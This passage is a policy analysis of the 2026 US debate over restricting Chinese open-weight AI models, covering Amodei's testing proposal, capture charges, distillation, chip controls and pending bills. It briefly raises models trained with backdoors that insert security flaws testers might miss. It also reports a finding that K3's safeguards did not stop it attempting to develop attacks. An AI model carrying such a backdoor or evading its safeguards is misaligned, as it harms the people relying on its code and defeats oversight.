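3. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those of start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

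Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for some uses. He also accepted their remedy for unlawful distillation. He disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared they would help attackers more, because a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon while a defence could take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions.

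His reply doesn't address the argument for restrictions that Chinese models might harm the Americans who use them. Some people in the Washington discussions wanted to draw attention to possible backdoors. A model running on a company's own isolated servers cannot send data to China, but one that writes software could be trained to insert a security flaw that testers might miss. This risk is a much stronger reason to keep such models out of sensitive systems than to stop a company from using them to sort customer reviews.

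### Sacks and the charge of capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and outside White House adviser, wrote on July 19 that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", and called them a duopoly by revenue. After the letter came out, he wrote that the entire technology industry except Anthropic had declared support for open source. That was an exaggeration, since neither Apple nor Oracle was on Microsoft's list on August 3.

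The best evidence for the charge comes from an anonymous source close to the administration, who told Axios that leading labs or their allies had come to officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. If accurate, this shows repeated attempts at capture. However, the source did not name the labs and seems to have opposed the restrictions, having warned of their chilling effect. Amodei's denial covers only Anthropic, so his statement and the source's could both be true if the proposals came from another lab, or from an ally acting without Anthropic's approval.

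Shortly before the letter, Axios also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. An OpenAI spokesperson said that China's advances were no argument against openness. But the warnings could benefit both companies by alarming officials, even if neither company asked for a ban or any other specific rule.

Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but wrote that this had never been his goal. Nobody outside Anthropic can verify his motives, so it is easier to examine which rules each company supported and how those rules would affect its rivals.

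### Interests and positions

| Party | Commercial interest | Position | Does interest predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells closed models and gains if cheap rivals disappear | Did not sign; opposed a ban; wanted chip controls, action on distillation and testing | Mostly, but not its opposition to a ban |
| OpenAI | Sells closed models, publishes a few open-weight ones | Warned about open weights, then signed | Not the signature |
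| Google | Sells closed models and cloud services; its parent has invested in Anthropic | Signed over the first weekend | Only partly |
| Chip makers, such as Nvidia and AMD | Sell processors for every kind of model | Signed | Yes |
| Cloud firms, such as Microsoft and Amazon | Rent out machines for every kind of model | Signed | Yes |
| Application companies, such as Perplexity and Replit | Want cheap models and several suppliers | Signed | Yes |
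| Start-ups in the Little Tech Association | The same, with less money to absorb higher prices | Opposed a ban | Yes |
| Chinese labs, such as Moonshot and Alibaba | Want foreign users and access to American chips and models | Did not sign; their government rejected the distillation charge | Yes, for their government's reply |

Nvidia's support for open-weight models is the easiest to explain. These models can spread AI use and so raise sales of Nvidia's chips, as Shepard (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. By October, Nvidia had invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models. It has also opposed export controls on its chips, leading a successful lobbying campaign in 2025 against a bill that would have made chip makers serve American customers before Chinese ones.

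OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by its main business. All three big closed labs depend on selling access to their models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* observed, but only two of them signed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, met journalists on July 23, the day before the letter. Fortune (2026) reports that he made his opposition to a ban clear without stating it directly, repeating that "having more models is a good thing".

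Signing had few downsides for OpenAI. The text doesn't mention Chinese developers and condemns unlawful copying, so a signatory could still support sanctions against Moonshot for distillation. Signing was also consistent with OpenAI's own gpt-oss models and spared the company the criticism that Anthropic received. The signature is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if Congress considered a specific restriction.

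Anthropic's opposition to a ban goes against its immediate commercial interest. But the company gave up fairly little by taking this position, because chip controls and action on distillation would slow down the same Chinese rivals as a ban would.

### Which measures would entrench the closed labs

A ban on Chinese models would have helped the closed labs most quickly. In the earlier pricing example, an open-weight model worth $8 per task limited the leader's price to $3. If that model were Chinese and the best American substitute were worth $7, a ban would raise the limit to $4. American open-weight models would still have given customers some protection against higher prices, though less in July than in December, because Reflection's first model came out in October and Amazon's on December 1. American labs would also still have competed with Chinese models abroad, where customers could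 have kept using them.

Sanctions on particular companies are narrower than a ban. If the government had sanctioned only Moonshot, American users could have turned to DeepSeek or Alibaba. But Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), noted that the best open models and the best Chinese models are largely the same. Sanctioning every Chinese developer suspected of distillation would come close to a ban.

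The effect of a rule on distillation depends on how broadly lawmakers define it. A law against fraudulent accounts would burden only people who use them, but a law that treated all training on a competitor's outputs as theft would prevent newcomers from training on any leading model's outputs without a rival's permission. Large labs could still distill their own best models into cheaper ones. Advocates of open models told Axios that such a rule could restrict even models that their developers had built independently. Critics also say Anthropic is poorly placed to object to distillation, since it paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over pirated books.

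Labs can do much to counter distillation without a new law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes defences that Anthropic announced in October. Users can no longer edit a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning, and a two-stage system screens for accounts that copy the model's abilities in bulk. Anthropic said that these steps cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract by 90% to 99%, and that fewer than 0.1% of legitimate cases set off a false alarm. At that rate, up to 1,000 in every million honest users could still come under suspicion. Because this enforcement is private, accused customers can appeal to a court only in a contract dispute.

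Chip controls would probably help the closed labs more than a ban would in the long run. A ban removes Chinese models from one market, but a chip shortage delays or weakens them everywhere. Amodei's security argument does not depend on this commercial benefit, but Anthropic would still receive it. Nvidia, which is more dominant in its market than any lab is in its own, would lose sales.

Mandatory testing would be harder for open models to pass, even if the same duty applied to closed ones. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Anthropic could offer Fable to the public because it filters requests and watches for abuse. If Moonshot had trained that model and wanted to publish the weights, evaluators would have to assume that attackers would remove every safeguard. The open version could therefore fail a test that the closed version passed, even though their weights were identical.

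That difference reflects a real gap in risk, so a rule that recognises it is not regulatory capture in the strict sense. It would still leave the most capable models in the hands of closed labs, for a period that would depend on the threshold. If the threshold stayed at a fixed level of hacking skill, developers could never release the weights of a model above it, however ordinary that skill became. If regulators raised the threshold as defences improved, open-weight models would only arrive later. For anyone worried about concentrated power, the threshold and who sets it matter more than whether testing is compulsory.

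### Developers abroad and weights already downloaded

American regulators cannot compel Moonshot to submit a model before publishing it in China, but they can regulate Americans who host, sell or use the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

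The Entity List is poorly suited to cutting off American access to Chinese models, which Axios' source expected it to do. It formally governs what Americans send to a listed company, and someone who downloads a file sends the company almost nothing. A listing would probably affect users mainly by making their lawyers cautious. Full Treasury sanctions go further and forbid Americans to do business with the target, which would make it very hard for a large host to sign the agreement that K3's licence requires. However, Congress has exempted "information or informational materials" from many such sanctions, and it is unclear whether model weights qualify.

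Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring all models, including Chinese ones, to pass safety tests for access to the American market. This could work fairly well for the largest models, since few customers own enough processors to run K3 and most depend on a host. Hosts could refuse to run a model that had failed, even if its weights had been public for months. The requirement would not stop people from running smaller models on their own machines. For the same reason, Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* calls an outright ban on downloadable weights nearly impossible to enforce.

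The details would determine which hosts could stay in business. Small hosts would pay nothing extra if a government institute tested each model once and every host could rely on the result. But if each host had to guarantee a model's security and accept liability, as the 2025 proposal required, only the largest cloud companies could easily take the risk.

An institute can test published weights without the developer's help. In July the American and British institutes jointly tested K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks, according to Khanna (2026). Such findings can warn hosts and defenders, but only if they are published promptly. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI, the US institute, tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

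The United States would need the help of the developer's own government to stop publication itself. Amodei accepted that testing would have to be global and include China. He thought limited cooperation against biological weapons was possible because China would also be at risk. Uren reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. If it imposed them, American companies could lose access to the next Chinese model without any decision by Washington.

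### What Washington had decided by December

The first decision favoured open weights. On August 4 officials previewed the government's voluntary framework for reviewing new models to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Fung reported in *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* that open-weight models from Chinese competitors would not face the tests. Axios reported that the framework's text does not restrict open models after release. Chinese labs had little reason to join a voluntary scheme, and exempting their models from it did not amount to finding them safe. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were also considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

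The decision is hard to explain simply as capture by the closed labs, because they came under pressure to let the government review their models before release, while their open-weight competitors did not. Some experts told Axios that this could give Chinese developers an edge. In the letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), the senators similarly complained that unpredictable restrictions on American models gave customers more reason to adopt Chinese ones.

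By mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, Zhou reported. Congress was considering several other measures.

| Measure | What it would do | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act | Promote American open models and publish assessments of Chinese ones | Passed a House subcommittee, September 1 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models and software built on them | Introduced in the House, October 1 |
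| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Bar the Defense Department from using models of ten named Chinese companies, and models derived from them | Proposed in the Senate's text, mid-October |
| FRONTIER Act | Make frontier developers publish risk plans, report incidents and accept outside review | Revised outline, November 19 |
| AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and Match Acts | Tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Cleared for the final defence bill, December 3 |

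The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would give the closed labs more competition. It would require the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from using American open models and help remove those barriers. The department would also have to assess foreign adversaries' models for risks such as data theft, censorship and help with weapons, and compare their cost and performance with those of American models, according to Rep. Gabe Evans' office (*Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). The bill contains no ban, and only models that Americans develop and release would qualify for support.

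The procurement bills are narrower than a commercial ban but could affect many American companies. Section 1651 covers models that derive substantially from a Chinese one through fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging. The internal model that the coding company Cursor built on Alibaba's Qwen would probably count. Thinking Machines' Inkling is a less clear case because its developers used Kimi K2.5 only to generate early training data. Suppliers that cannot tell whether a model is covered may avoid Chinese models altogether, which is part of the purpose for some supporters. In a July letter, Senator Cotton's office proposed a government-wide ban on contractors' use of Chinese models, partly as a "demand signal" for American alternatives.

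Mandatory testing made less progress. The closest proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which provides for independent verification of frontier developers. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the act's sponsor hoped for a hearing in November. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff), the revised outline would set a national minimum and generally let states keep laws that are at least as protective. Any of these bills not enacted by early January will lapse with the outgoing Congress.

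Of Amodei's three measures, chip controls advanced furthest. On November 16 the Commerce Department announced its licensing rule for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. The rule applies above a threshold of computing power equal to roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need licences. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports an exemption for systems used by online retailers and social media companies. Alibaba and Tencent run such businesses and also train AI models, so the exemption's effect depends largely on how the department separates the two kinds of work.

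Concern about Nvidia helped advance the controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes bipartisan criticism over Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore accused of helping China obtain restricted chips. On December 3, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the three chip bills in the annual defence package, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland). Congress had not yet passed the package, but it had passed one every year for half a century.

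As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China. Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution and allow the exports unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override him.
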